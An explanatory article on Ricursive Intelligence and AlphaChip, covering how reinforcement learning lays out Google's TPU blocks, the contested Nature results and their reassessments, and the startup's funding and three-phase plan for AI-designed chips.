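# Ricursive Intelligence: AI-designed chips and recursive self-improvement

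## AlphaChip: how a program learned to lay out chips at Google, 2018 to 2024

Ricursive Intelligence is a company in Palo Alto, California, that wants AI to design computer chips. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded it in 2025 and named it after a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips are used to train better AI. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then does the same.

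The founders base their case for this loop largely on AlphaChip, a program they began building at Google in 2018. It computes where a chip's large components should go on the silicon. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

### Where floorplanning fits in chip design

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast, and on how much power. Architects divide the work among units, and logic designers describe the behaviour of each unit in code. Verification engineers simulate that code to catch mistakes. A synthesis program then turns the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Physical design gives every component a location and every connection a path. After final checks, the company sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the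 factory manufactures, packages and tests the chips. Engineers do much of this work with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence.

AlphaChip automates floorplanning, the step of chip design that sets the positions of the macros, which are large pre-designed components, usually memory blocks, placed whole on the silicon. *Placement in Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yu, 2021) divides the making of a chip into eight stages and physical design into five steps: floorplanning, placing the small components, building the clock network, routing the wires, and meeting the timing requirements.

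A leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, an investor's account. If floorplanning took three months of a 30-month project, a program that did it instantly would shorten the project by a tenth, or by less if other work was going on at the same time.

The step is still laborious. A human designer draws up a floorplan, waits up to 72 hours for EDA tools to evaluate it, and then revises it or asks the logic designers to change their code. Estimates of the total effort vary, even within Google. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of several weeks per block. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) gives months.

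### How the program places a block

The *Nature* paper contains the full method. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding the outcomes of its own attempts.

A TPU consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computation core, and AlphaChip works on one block at a time. Each block in the paper's main test holds up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells, the logic gates that do the computing. AlphaChip treats the block as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. Millions of nodes are too many to handle, so a conventional program first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters. AlphaChip represents the silicon as a grid of at most 128 by 128 squares, and the experiments used about 30 by 30.

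A neural network then turns the graph into numbers that the rest of the program can use. Each node starts with numbers describing its type, width, height, position and connections. The network computes numbers for each edge from the two nodes that the edge connects, then updates each node using the average of its edges. After several rounds, a macro's numbers also reflect components a few connections away.

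Mirhoseini and her co-authors first trained this network to predict how well a layout would score, using 10,000 layouts they had generated, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. They reasoned that a network that could do this for unfamiliar circuits must have captured what matters about a circuit. They then removed its final prediction layer and used the rest as the front end of the placement program.

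The program places macros one at a time, starting with the largest, because a large macro left until late might not fit. For each macro, it computes a probability for every square of the grid. A mask rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or push the local density above 60 per cent. The program then picks one of the remaining squares at random, weighted by the probabilities.

Once AlphaChip has placed all the macros, a conventional algorithm places the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull components together and adds a force that pushes overlapping components apart. AlphaChip receives a reward only after this step. Every earlier move earns zero, so a single number has to score up to several hundred decisions, and the program needs tens of thousands of examples to learn which placements tend to lead to a high reward.

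### The reward, and the engineers who rejected the first one

EDA tools could not evaluate that many attempts, because one full evaluation can take days. AlphaChip therefore needed a proxy cost, an estimate of a layout's quality that a computer can calculate in milliseconds.

Goldie and Mirhoseini took their first measure, half-perimeter wirelength, from the academic literature. It is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that encloses all the components a connection joins. For components at grid positions (2, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 7), the paper's version of the formula gives (5 − 2 + 1) + (7 − 3 + 1) = 9.

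In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Goldie recalled that the TPU engineers were "kind of angry" to be shown such results. They wanted to know about wire length after routing, congestion, timing violations, power and area, so the researchers worked with them to build new cost functions. Mustafa Yazgan, a chip engineer and co-author of the paper, developed fast estimates of congestion. The researchers then ran the commercial tools on their layouts to show that layouts with good proxy scores also did well on the engineers' measures. Goldie said they brought the team new data every week for about two years. The engineers had reason to be cautious, because each block had an owner who would answer for any fault in the program's layout.

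The 2020 preprint combined wirelength and congestion. The *Nature* version added density:

reward = − wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

Wirelength here is the normalised sum of the half-perimeters. Congestion is the average load on the wiring in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density reflects how tightly components fill its squares. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01.

This example compares two invented layouts of the same block. Their values are close to those that Google's public code repository, *Circuit Training*, gives for Ariane, an open-source processor: about 0.10 for wirelength, 0.92 for congestion and 0.55 for density.

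| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| Congestion | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Density | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Reward with λ = 0.01, γ = 0.01 | −0.1151 | −0.1162 |
| Reward with λ = 0.5, γ = 1.0 | −1.135 | −0.974 |

With the paper's weights, layout A's total is 0.100 + 0.0095 + 0.0056 = 0.1151, which ranks it narrowly ahead of layout B, even though B has about a quarter less congestion for 4 per cent more wire. The last row uses the weights in Google's released code, which put layout B clearly ahead. Slides from UCSD (the University of California, San Diego) show the two sets of weights side by side.

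The choice of weights therefore matters. In the example, wirelength makes up 87 per cent of layout A's cost under the paper's weights, even though the TPU engineers had rejected it as the sole measure. Mirhoseini and colleagues also tried other weights, and found that on one TPU block a congestion weight of 0.1 gave the best balance, with low congestion, little extra wire and better timing.

A program can also score well on the proxy it optimises but produce a poor chip. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, ran six placement algorithms on 20 circuits and carried the layouts through to a final design. The usual quick proxy measures correlated only weakly with final power, performance and area. The measurements that matter for AlphaChip are therefore those from commercial EDA tools.

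### Why pre-training was the central claim

Older placement software starts every block from scratch, so it doesn't improve with experience. Google's researchers claimed that AlphaChip does improve, because it is pre-trained on other chip blocks before it works on a new one. It can then place the new block in under a second, or train on it for some hours first to get a better result.

Their experiments supported this. On the test blocks, a program trained from scratch for 24 hours scored worse than a pre-trained one after 12 hours of further training. On Ariane, the pre-trained version settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) reported in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that layouts of an unseen block improved when the number of practice blocks rose from 2 to 5, and again when it rose to 20. With only two practice blocks, the program soon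 began to fit those two too closely and got worse on new ones.

Pre-training lets AlphaChip learn from each finished chip, so its layouts should improve from one generation to the next. Without pre-training, it is a fairly compute-intensive way to search for a layout. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call learning from experience the method's "key advantage" and compare testing it without pre-training to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. Mirhoseini told Sequoia that this ability to learn helped persuade her the work could become a company.

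The *Circuit Training* page, however, reports that training from scratch on Ariane with improved code matched or beat the results of fine-tuning a pre-trained model. Ariane is only one public block, and small by Google's standards, but the result suggests that better engineering can make up for some missing pre-training. AlphaChip got better because people gave it more blocks to train on, which is not recursive self-improvement. In the *Nature* experiments, it also trained on Nvidia graphics processors rather than on the TPUs it was helping to lay out.

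### The results of 2021

For the main comparison, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then gave it up to six hours on each of five new blocks. They compared its layouts with layouts by Google's engineers that were used in the previous TPU, and with layouts from RePlAce, the leading academic placement program. A commercial EDA tool placed the standard cells and measured the results. In the table, total negative slack is the sum of how late signals arrive across the block. Lower is better in every column.

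| Block | Wire (m): RePlAce | Wire (m): engineers | Wire (m): AlphaChip | Total slack (ns): RePlAce | Total slack (ns): engineers | Total slack (ns): AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.14 | 51.12 | 51.29 | 233.7 | 47.6 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 61.07 | 62.92 | 59.11 | 6.6 | 98.1 | 170 |
| 3 | 18.84 | 20.74 | 20.80 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 27.37 | 29.16 | 28.50 | 11.2 | 17.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 31.83 | 37.99 | 36.59 | 254.6 | 97.2 | 141.0 |

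AlphaChip's layouts used 2 to 6 per cent less wire than the engineers' on three blocks and very slightly more on the other two. They needed less area on four blocks and less power on three. Their latest signal was less late on all five, by 84 picoseconds against 136 on block 1, for example. But their total slack was worse on three of the five, including block 2, where it was 170 against the engineers' 98.1. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which calls the layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. A fairer summary would be that AlphaChip matched a skilled team overall within hours.

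RePlAce used less wire than AlphaChip on blocks 3, 4 and 5, and it ran in under an hour on a single processor. AlphaChip needed 16 machines, each with one graphics processor and ten ordinary processors. But Mirhoseini and her co-authors judged RePlAce's layouts of blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable, because signals arrived too late or the wiring was too crowded for later stages to repair. They had run RePlAce without its option for optimising timing, which may have made its results worse.

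They also tested simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps every change that improves it, and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse so that the search does not get stuck. After 80 runs of 18 hours each with different settings, its best layouts had on average 14.4 per cent more wirelength and 24.1 per cent more congestion than AlphaChip's, by the proxy measures. Google's engineers still used it in the first production run, where they applied it to AlphaChip's finished layouts and cut the wirelength by about another 1 per cent.

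Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020, in which the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked unlabelled layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, human engineers second and commercial software third. It beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. This is the most persuasive of the comparisons, since the judges had no stake in the program and did not know which layouts it had produced. Nobody outside Google can repeat the test, because the blocks are confidential and the software licences forbid public comparisons. Other researchers have since challenged the published results.

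### Use in Google's chips

In September 2024 Google named the program AlphaChip, released a version pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and described its use in production. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* lists the v5e, v5p and Trillium as TPU generations that used it. AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, and Goldie and colleagues date the tape-outs to August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Google also adopted seven of its layouts in Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. AlphaChip's layouts used 3.2 per cent less wire than human experts' layouts for the v5e and 6.2 per cent less for Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

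Some accounts credit AlphaChip with three TPU generations and others with four, and both can be right. Goldie told Sequoia that one more generation had used the program after the 2024 announcement, which makes four. The fourth is almost certainly Ironwood, which reached customers in November 2025. But Marini (2025), in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, writes on Google's blog of "the last three TPU generations, including Ironwood". The counts differ because there were two v5 chips, the v5e and v5p. Google numbers Trillium as its sixth generation and Ironwood as its seventh, so the v5 chips are one generation by number but two if each design is counted.

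Rising adoption is good evidence that the layouts work, because a faulty TPU would cost Google far more than a research paper could earn it, but it doesn't show how much they improve the chip. Shorter wires generally carry signals sooner and use less energy, so a saving of 6 per cent is worth having. It does not make a chip 6 per cent faster, because the slowest signal path limits the clock speed, and an average over all the wires in a block reveals little about that path. On block 2 in the *Nature* comparison, AlphaChip used 6 per cent less wire, but timing was worse, with total slack rising by nearly three quarters. On block 1 it used slightly more wire than the engineers and had better timing.

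The percentages also describe blocks rather than whole chips. Goldie said that engineers chose an AlphaChip layout only if it beat their own on every metric. If Google's averages cover only the chosen layouts, they leave out the blocks where humans did better. Google DeepMind wrote that the program yields "higher-performance chips" but gave no figure for the gain in speed or power. Google says Ironwood delivers more than four times the performance per chip of the previous generation, and a few per cent less wire could account for very little of that.

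## The dispute over AlphaChip's results, 2022 to 2026

The *Nature* results depend on how good the competing layouts were. Mirhoseini and her co-authors chose the competitors and ran the competing software themselves, mostly on blocks that nobody outside Google can see. Critics inside and outside the company have since compared AlphaChip with better-tuned competitors, and it has usually lost. Goldie and Mirhoseini reply that the critics did not run AlphaChip properly.

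### The critique inside Google

A second group at Google, with some outside co-authors, made the first such comparison in "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement", a manuscript that came out in March 2022. Its authors included Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager at Google, and Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement.

*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) describes a test of AlphaChip against an improved version of simulated annealing, the method of random changes that AlphaChip had beaten in the *Nature* paper. The improved version could make two more kinds of change than the *Nature* version and started from a more sensible layout, and both methods had the same computing time. On 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits, the improved annealing typically beat AlphaChip in less time. On one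 IBM circuit, AlphaChip's layout had a wirelength of 44.1, against 27.5 for RePlAce, the academic placement program.

Google refused to let the group publish. An internal committee found the conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments", according to a court declaration that Goldie and colleagues quote. The committee also noted that another team had reproduced AlphaChip's results on the original data. Goldie and Mirhoseini had given the committee short scripts, and they say AlphaChip beat the improved annealing when run with them. Outsiders can't check the TPU results, but researchers at UCSD later repeated the tests on public circuits. Annealing produced shorter wirelength than AlphaChip on 16 of the 17 IBM circuits, and RePlAce did so on all 17.

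Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)* reports that this came after the committee's rejection, when the group hoped to take the matter to Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board. Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) alleges wrongful termination and a violation of section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers. Markov says the suit also alleges that Google had obtained better results from commercial tools before it submitted the paper. Google's side filed a declaration from an investigator, who recalled Chatterjee saying that he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion".

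In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused Google's request to throw out Chatterjee's claims, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. There appears to be no public report of a trial, settlement or final judgment since then. The case is about why Google fired him, so a court could decide it without determining whether AlphaChip is better than simulated annealing.

### The San Diego tests of 2023

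*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger comparison, run at UCSD. Andrew Kahng, one of the senior researchers, had helped develop RePlAce. The team used Google's released code and reverse-engineered two parts that Google had supplied only as compiled programs.

The researchers used three open-source designs: Ariane, with 133 macros, BlackParrot, with 220, and MemPool Group, with 324. They prepared each in an open 45-nanometre technology and a commercial 12-nanometre one, making six test cases. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, RePlAce, Nvidia's AutoDMP, a commercial placer from Cadence, and human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and UCSD. They measured each layout after Cadence tools had routed and optimised it, a later stage than Google had used for its own measurements.

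AlphaChip trained from scratch on eight graphics processors while 26 programs collected its experience. The annealing ran 320 attempts in parallel for 12.5 hours, and the team kept the layout with the best proxy cost.

The Cadence placer and AutoDMP used less wire than AlphaChip in all six cases, by up to 41 per cent. Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in five cases and had a better proxy cost in four. The human experts did better than AlphaChip on the two larger designs. The timing results were more mixed. AlphaChip had better total slack than annealing in four cases, and on the 45-nanometre Ariane it had the best timing of all six methods, although it used the most wire.

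### Markov's critique and the starting positions

*The False Dawn* (Markov, June 2023) combined the Google manuscript with the San Diego results and concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a revised version in November 2024.

Markov ran no new experiments, and he had co-written one of the two studies he was assessing. He also worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues complain that he disclosed neither his co-authorship nor his employer in the article. Both are relevant to judging his assessment, although the commercial placer that did so well in the San Diego tests came from Cadence, Synopsys's main rival.

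His most specific charge concerns information AlphaChip received before it started. Google's code takes rough positions for all the components, computed beforehand by commercial Synopsys software, and uses them when it groups standard cells into clusters. The *Nature* paper did not mention this. AlphaChip's layouts of Ariane needed 7 to 10 per cent less wire with these positions than when the San Diego team placed every component at a single point instead.

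Goldie and colleagues answered that placing everything at one point had spoiled the clusters, and that the fair test was to leave the step out. They did so on a block of the sixth-generation TPU. Wirelength improved slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133, and total slack worsened slightly, from 2.47 to 2.58. The San Diego team later repeated its own experiment with newer code and a 7-nanometre Ariane, and this time the layouts made without the commercial positions used slightly less wire. The paper should have disclosed the step, but the step probably does not explain AlphaChip's results.

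Markov also objects that the headline time of "under six hours" leaves out the 48 hours of pre-training. This is a fair complaint about a test on five blocks, but it matters much less to a company that pre-trains once and then lays out dozens of blocks.

A more damaging problem is that the *Nature* table gives one result per block for each method, although timing results vary a great deal between runs of the same program. On the 45-nanometre Ariane, the standard deviation of AlphaChip's total slack was more than half its average. Some of the timing differences in the table, whichever method they favour, could therefore be due to chance.

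Markov goes further and alleges cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training. Goldie and colleagues deny all of it and say he gives no evidence. He does document omissions, such as the number and sizes of the macros in each TPU block, and shows that Google could have run competing methods better. These problems weaken the paper's claims but do not establish an intention to deceive. Nobody can test his suspicion of leakage without the TPU blocks.

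### The reply, and the updated assessment

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean aim most of their technical argument at the San Diego tests. They object that the team had not pre-trained AlphaChip, had used 26 experience collectors instead of 512 and eight graphics processors instead of 16, had stopped training too early, and had tested on old chip technologies. The first objection was the most serious because Google's researchers had claimed so much for pre-training. The San Diego team had followed the instructions in Google's repository, which then offered no pre-trained model.

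Google released a pre-trained model in 2024, and Cheng and colleagues then redid their assessment, fine-tuning that model. They raised the number of collectors to 256, doubled the length of training and added designs in ASAP7, an academic 7-nanometre technology. They also improved the annealing so that copies of stronger parallel attempts replace weaker ones. A peer-reviewed engineering journal accepted the updated assessment in December 2025.

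The table gives their results for three of the larger cases. For the 12-nanometre cases, wire is relative to AlphaChip's and slack is in clock periods. Lower is better throughout.

| Test case | Measure | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | Cadence placer | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | Wire (m) | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| | Total slack (ns) | 1,448.6 | 424.8 | 240.4 | 356.6 |
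| | Hours | 58.3 | 9.8 | 0.7 | – |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | Wire | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| | Total slack | 42.7 | 45.5 | 138.9 | 15.4 |
| | Hours | 51.1 | 8.9 | 0.3 | – |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | Wire | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Total slack | 2,061.6 | 1,499.3 | 1,961.3 | 1,766.5 |
| | Hours | 89.8 | 10.7 | 1.2 | – |

On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 22 per cent more wire than annealing and 45 per cent more than the Cadence placer. It also used about 43 times as many thread-hours as annealing, running on 576 processor threads for 58.3 hours while annealing ran on 80 threads for 9.8 hours. That ratio excludes AlphaChip's eight graphics processors. The results were closer at 12 nanometres, where AlphaChip had better timing than the Cadence placer on BlackParrot and used slightly less wire than annealing on MemPool Group.

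Timing results varied so much between runs that a result from a single run should count for little. Nine runs of AlphaChip from scratch on the 7-nanometre Ariane gave total slacks from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, with an average of 160. Ten runs of annealing ranged from 37 to 141 and averaged 94. Annealing also used 11 per cent less wire on average, and this comparison is fairly reliable because the amount of wire varied by only a few per cent between runs.

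Pre-training helped on larger circuits. On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, it cut AlphaChip's wire length from 11.38 metres to 8.88. The team also joined four copies of Google's public Ariane into one circuit of 532 macros. Training from scratch failed on this circuit, but the pre-trained model produced a usable layout. On the ordinary Ariane, pre-training saved little time, contrary to what Google's researchers had reported. The gains on larger circuits support Goldie and Mirhoseini's claim that AlphaChip learns something from other blocks. Even with pre-training, however, AlphaChip did not match annealing, which used 12 per cent less wire on the fourfold Ariane and took 10 hours instead of 189.

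The updated assessment fully answered the objection about pre-training. It largely answered the one about early stopping, although training remained unstable: one run could succeed and another fail with identical settings. It only partly answered the objection about computing power, because its 256 collectors and eight graphics processors were still half of what the *Nature* paper used. Cheng and colleagues argue that more collectors would mainly save time, and they cite advice from Google's own researchers in favour of the eight-processor set-up, but nobody has published a full-scale run on these circuits.

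The objection about old technologies also remains partly valid. For the Ariane circuits in a commercial 7-nanometre technology, the team published wirelength estimates and proxy costs but no fully routed results. Its routed 7-nanometre results come from ASAP7, which no factory uses to make chips. A TPU block might suit AlphaChip better than any of these designs, and Google's reward may be better tuned to such blocks.

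Goldie and colleagues had also called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later, so Cheng and colleagues tried two older versions of the Cadence placer that predate the *Nature* paper. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, the older versions used 0.88 metres of wire, the newer version 0.84, and AlphaChip trained from scratch about 1.01. A strong commercial alternative therefore already existed in 2021, at least for circuits like this one. Google's blind test of 2020 had favoured AlphaChip on TPU blocks. Both findings could be true, because the circuits differ and Google did not name the commercial programs it tested.

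The critics had their own interests. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, and AlphaChip's reputation rested partly on beating it. Resistance from developers of older methods might explain why some people looked so hard for faults, but it does not explain the measurements. Cheng and colleagues have published their code and data, and they report that other researchers, including groups led by Sung-Kyu Lim and Stephan Held, reproduced the annealing results. As of November 2025, they knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

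### Whether a good proxy cost means a good chip

Cheng and colleagues also tested how well AlphaChip's proxy cost predicts final quality, using 30 of its layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane. They used Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings agree on the order of every pair and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. The proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with routed wire, 0.32 with power and 0.09 with total slack. If two of these layouts were picked at random, the one with the better proxy cost would have less wire about 70 per cent of the time, but better total slack only about 55 per cent of the time.

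Goldie and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this experiment for using a single 45-nanometre circuit and leaving out layouts with a poor proxy cost. Leaving those out tends to lower a correlation, since the remaining layouts are fairly similar. They also pointed out that Nvidia's AutoDMP team had found that similar cost measures correlate with final results. The proxy may well separate bad layouts from decent ones, but late in training AlphaChip has to choose among decent ones, and there the proxy is a poor predictor of timing.

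The benchmark by Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in quick proxy measures. It did not include AlphaChip, so its findings are more relevant to training with such measures than to AlphaChip itself.

Later work has not solved the problem. According to *DiversePlace* (2026), learning-based placement programs still commonly optimise half-perimeter wirelength, the measure the TPU engineers had rejected, because routed wirelength and final checks require too much computation during training. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other influences on quality, including power delivery and the space left around macros, and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of writing it as a formula.

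### What *Nature* did

On 20 September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the paper, warning that its performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating. The next day the journal retracted the commentary it had published alongside the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports. Kahng had written the commentary and, according to Communications of the ACM, had also been one of the paper's peer reviewers. In 2021 he had told readers that the results "can indeed seem magical". By the time of the retraction, his team had published its first tests.

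The investigation, which included a second round of peer review, ended in April 2024 in the authors' favour. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as telling them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal published the authors' addendum and removed the warning. Markov objects that the addendum mostly repeats earlier arguments and adds results from just one more confidential TPU block.

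*Nature*'s decision counts against the allegations of misconduct, since the editors knew of them when they let the paper stand. It has less bearing on whether AlphaChip beats good alternatives today. The most thorough evidence on that question, the updated San Diego assessment, appeared more than a year after the decision.

### Superiority and use

AlphaChip generally loses to commercial software and well-tuned annealing on the circuits used in public comparisons, which anyone with the computing power can repeat. The evidence for its use in TPUs, however, comes from Google. Markov suggests that Google may have used an inferior in-house tool on blocks that don't affect the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, given how much Google has at stake in a TPU.

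Their answer is persuasive but incomplete. An engineer who chose AlphaChip's layout over a hand-made one may not have compared it with the best layout annealing could produce in the same time. Google could have had good reasons to use AlphaChip even if another program would have worked as well.

The chip company MediaTek announced in September 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips. This makes AlphaChip harder to dismiss as a Google showpiece, although the evidence is again a company's account of its own use. Investors who value Ricursive partly on this record have good grounds to believe that its founders can get AI-made layouts into working chips, but much weaker grounds to believe that reinforcement learning was the best way to produce those layouts.

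## The company: founders, money, plan and first model, 2025 and 2026

Goldie and Mirhoseini joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, on the same day. They left together for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returned together to Google, and left again to start Ricursive, according to AIChief's *Ricursive Intelligence's $335M Surge*, which retells a TechCrunch interview. By the time they returned, Google had merged Brain into Google DeepMind. Goldie studied for her doctorate at Stanford, and Mirhoseini taught computer science there. Goldie is Ricursive's chief executive, and Mirhoseini is its chief technology officer.

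### What the founders bring from language models

At Anthropic, both co-wrote *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), which has roughly 50 authors and describes a way to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers wrote a list of principles. The model answered provocative questions, criticised each answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers used those choices to train another model, whose scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful.

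Mirhoseini has also worked on getting more out of a given amount of computing. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced a layer made of up to thousands of small networks, called experts, with a selector that sends each word to only a few of them. This mixture-of-experts design lets a model grow without a proportional increase in computation per word. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), on which she was the senior author, tested how results change when a model attempts the same problem many times. On a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9 per cent when given one attempt at each bug and 56 per cent when given 250, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests.

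Repeated attempts are useful in chip design, as in programming, because software can check the results. The founders put more emphasis on computer-generated training examples, known as synthetic data. Goldie told Sequoia Capital that open-source chip designs are not very informative, and that Ricursive does not want to train on customers' designs because each customer's data should stay private and separate. She and Mirhoseini had generated training data for programming tasks at Anthropic and Google, and she expects the same approach to produce far more chip data than any customer could share.

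It may not work as well for chips. A generated program is useful practice if it runs and passes its tests, but a generated circuit also has to resemble the circuits that companies build. AlphaChip's published gains from pre-training came from real TPU blocks, which belong to Google.

### The money

*Ricursive Intelligence Launches Frontier AI Lab to Transform Semiconductor Design* (Nenni, 2025) reproduces the company's launch announcement of 2 December 2025. Sequoia led a first round of $35 million at a valuation of $750 million. Less than eight weeks later, Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, including the new money. Lightspeed Venture Partners led this round, and the other investors included DST Global, Felicis, Sequoia and NVentures, Nvidia's venture capital arm.

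Ricursive's valuation, excluding the new money, rose nearly fivefold between the two rounds, from $750 million to $3.7 billion. The company had fewer than ten employees at the time, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report. In *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence*, Chahal, Mhatre and Cader (2026), who work for Lightspeed, mention "rapid technical progress" but give no results. They base their case on AlphaChip's record at Google and on the staff, who came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Apple and Cadence.

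Nvidia's stake is not public. Ricursive sold 7.5 per cent of the company to at least seven investors in the January round, so Nvidia probably bought only a small share. Ricursive also hopes to win Nvidia as a customer and trains its models on Nvidia hardware.

Ricursive appears not to have raised a later round. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese market analysis from late October, still gives the January valuation. Recursive Superintelligence, spelled with an "e", is a separate company led by Richard Socher. It launched with $650 million in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026).

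### The three-phase plan

Ricursive first wants to sell faster design tools to companies that already design chips. Mirhoseini named Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek as the kind of customer she meant. The tools would use language models for the stages of design that consist of writing code, and specialised programs for problems such as placement. She argued that language models alone would not be enough, because much of chip design involves large graphs and physical constraints.

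In the second phase, Ricursive would design chips for companies that have no chip designers. Goldie calls such companies "designless", by analogy with "fabless" companies such as Nvidia, which design chips but have them made by a manufacturer such as TSMC. A company that spends billions of dollars a year running one AI model could save money with a chip built for that model, but today it would need hundreds or thousands of specialists to design one. Goldie told TechCrunch that such a chip could give almost ten times the performance for the same total cost of ownership. This is a projection, and the company would save money only if it used the model long enough to recover the cost of the chip.

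The third phase is the loop the company is named after. "Why not build our own chips? Why not train our own models?" Goldie asked in the New York Times report. Mirhoseini argues that models now change much faster than chips, so engineers have to settle a chip's design before they know which models it will run. If design took weeks, they could develop chips and models together.

The third phase could hinder the first. A chip company has less reason to share its designs with a supplier that plans to make its own chips, and Huxiu expects companies like Ricursive to have more trouble getting partners and data than companies that only make tools. This makes synthetic data more important to the plan, since Ricursive may not get much real data.

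### Why faster timing analysis would matter

AlphaChip's proxy cost predicted timing poorly in the San Diego tests. Engineers check timing with static timing analysis, in which software adds up the delays along the paths a signal can take from one clocked storage element to the next and compares each total with the time before the next clock tick. The analysis is "static" because it looks for the worst case without simulating the chip running.

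Small variations in manufacturing make every delay uncertain, so the software treats each one as an average with a spread. *INSTA*, by Lu, Guo and colleagues, follows the method of PrimeTime, a standard Synopsys tool. The software sums the averages, sums the squares of the standard deviations, and uses an arrival time three standard deviations after the average. Suppose a path has two stages that take 230 and 240 picoseconds on average, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The total averages 470 picoseconds with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the software uses an arrival time of 470 + 3 × 5 = 485 picoseconds. A 2-gigahertz clock ticks every 500 picoseconds, which leaves a slack of about 15 picoseconds.

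A large block has millions of connections, and moving or resizing one component can change the timing of many paths, so engineers have to repeat the timing analysis after each change. Ricursive's founders reportedly claim to have made this analysis 100,000 times faster, although there appears to be no published test of the figure. If one analysis took an hour and a program had to learn from 20,000 layouts, the analyses would take more than two years on one machine. At the claimed speed, they would take 12 minutes, and the program could learn from the timing itself instead of a rough substitute.

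The saving would be much smaller if other steps stayed slow. An accurate analysis depends on where the wires run, and if routing also took an hour per layout, routing alone would still take 20,000 hours.

*INSTA* illustrates what such a figure might include. Lu and colleagues, then at Nvidia, analysed a circuit with 15 million pins in under a tenth of a second, and their results had a correlation of 0.999 with PrimeTime's. They copied the delay of each connection from PrimeTime and used a graphics processor to calculate only how the delays add up. The copying takes about ten minutes for a circuit of a million gates. When they used INSTA to check the effect of resizing gates in a commercial design process, it was 25 times faster than PrimeTime, which is a large gain but far less than 100,000 times.

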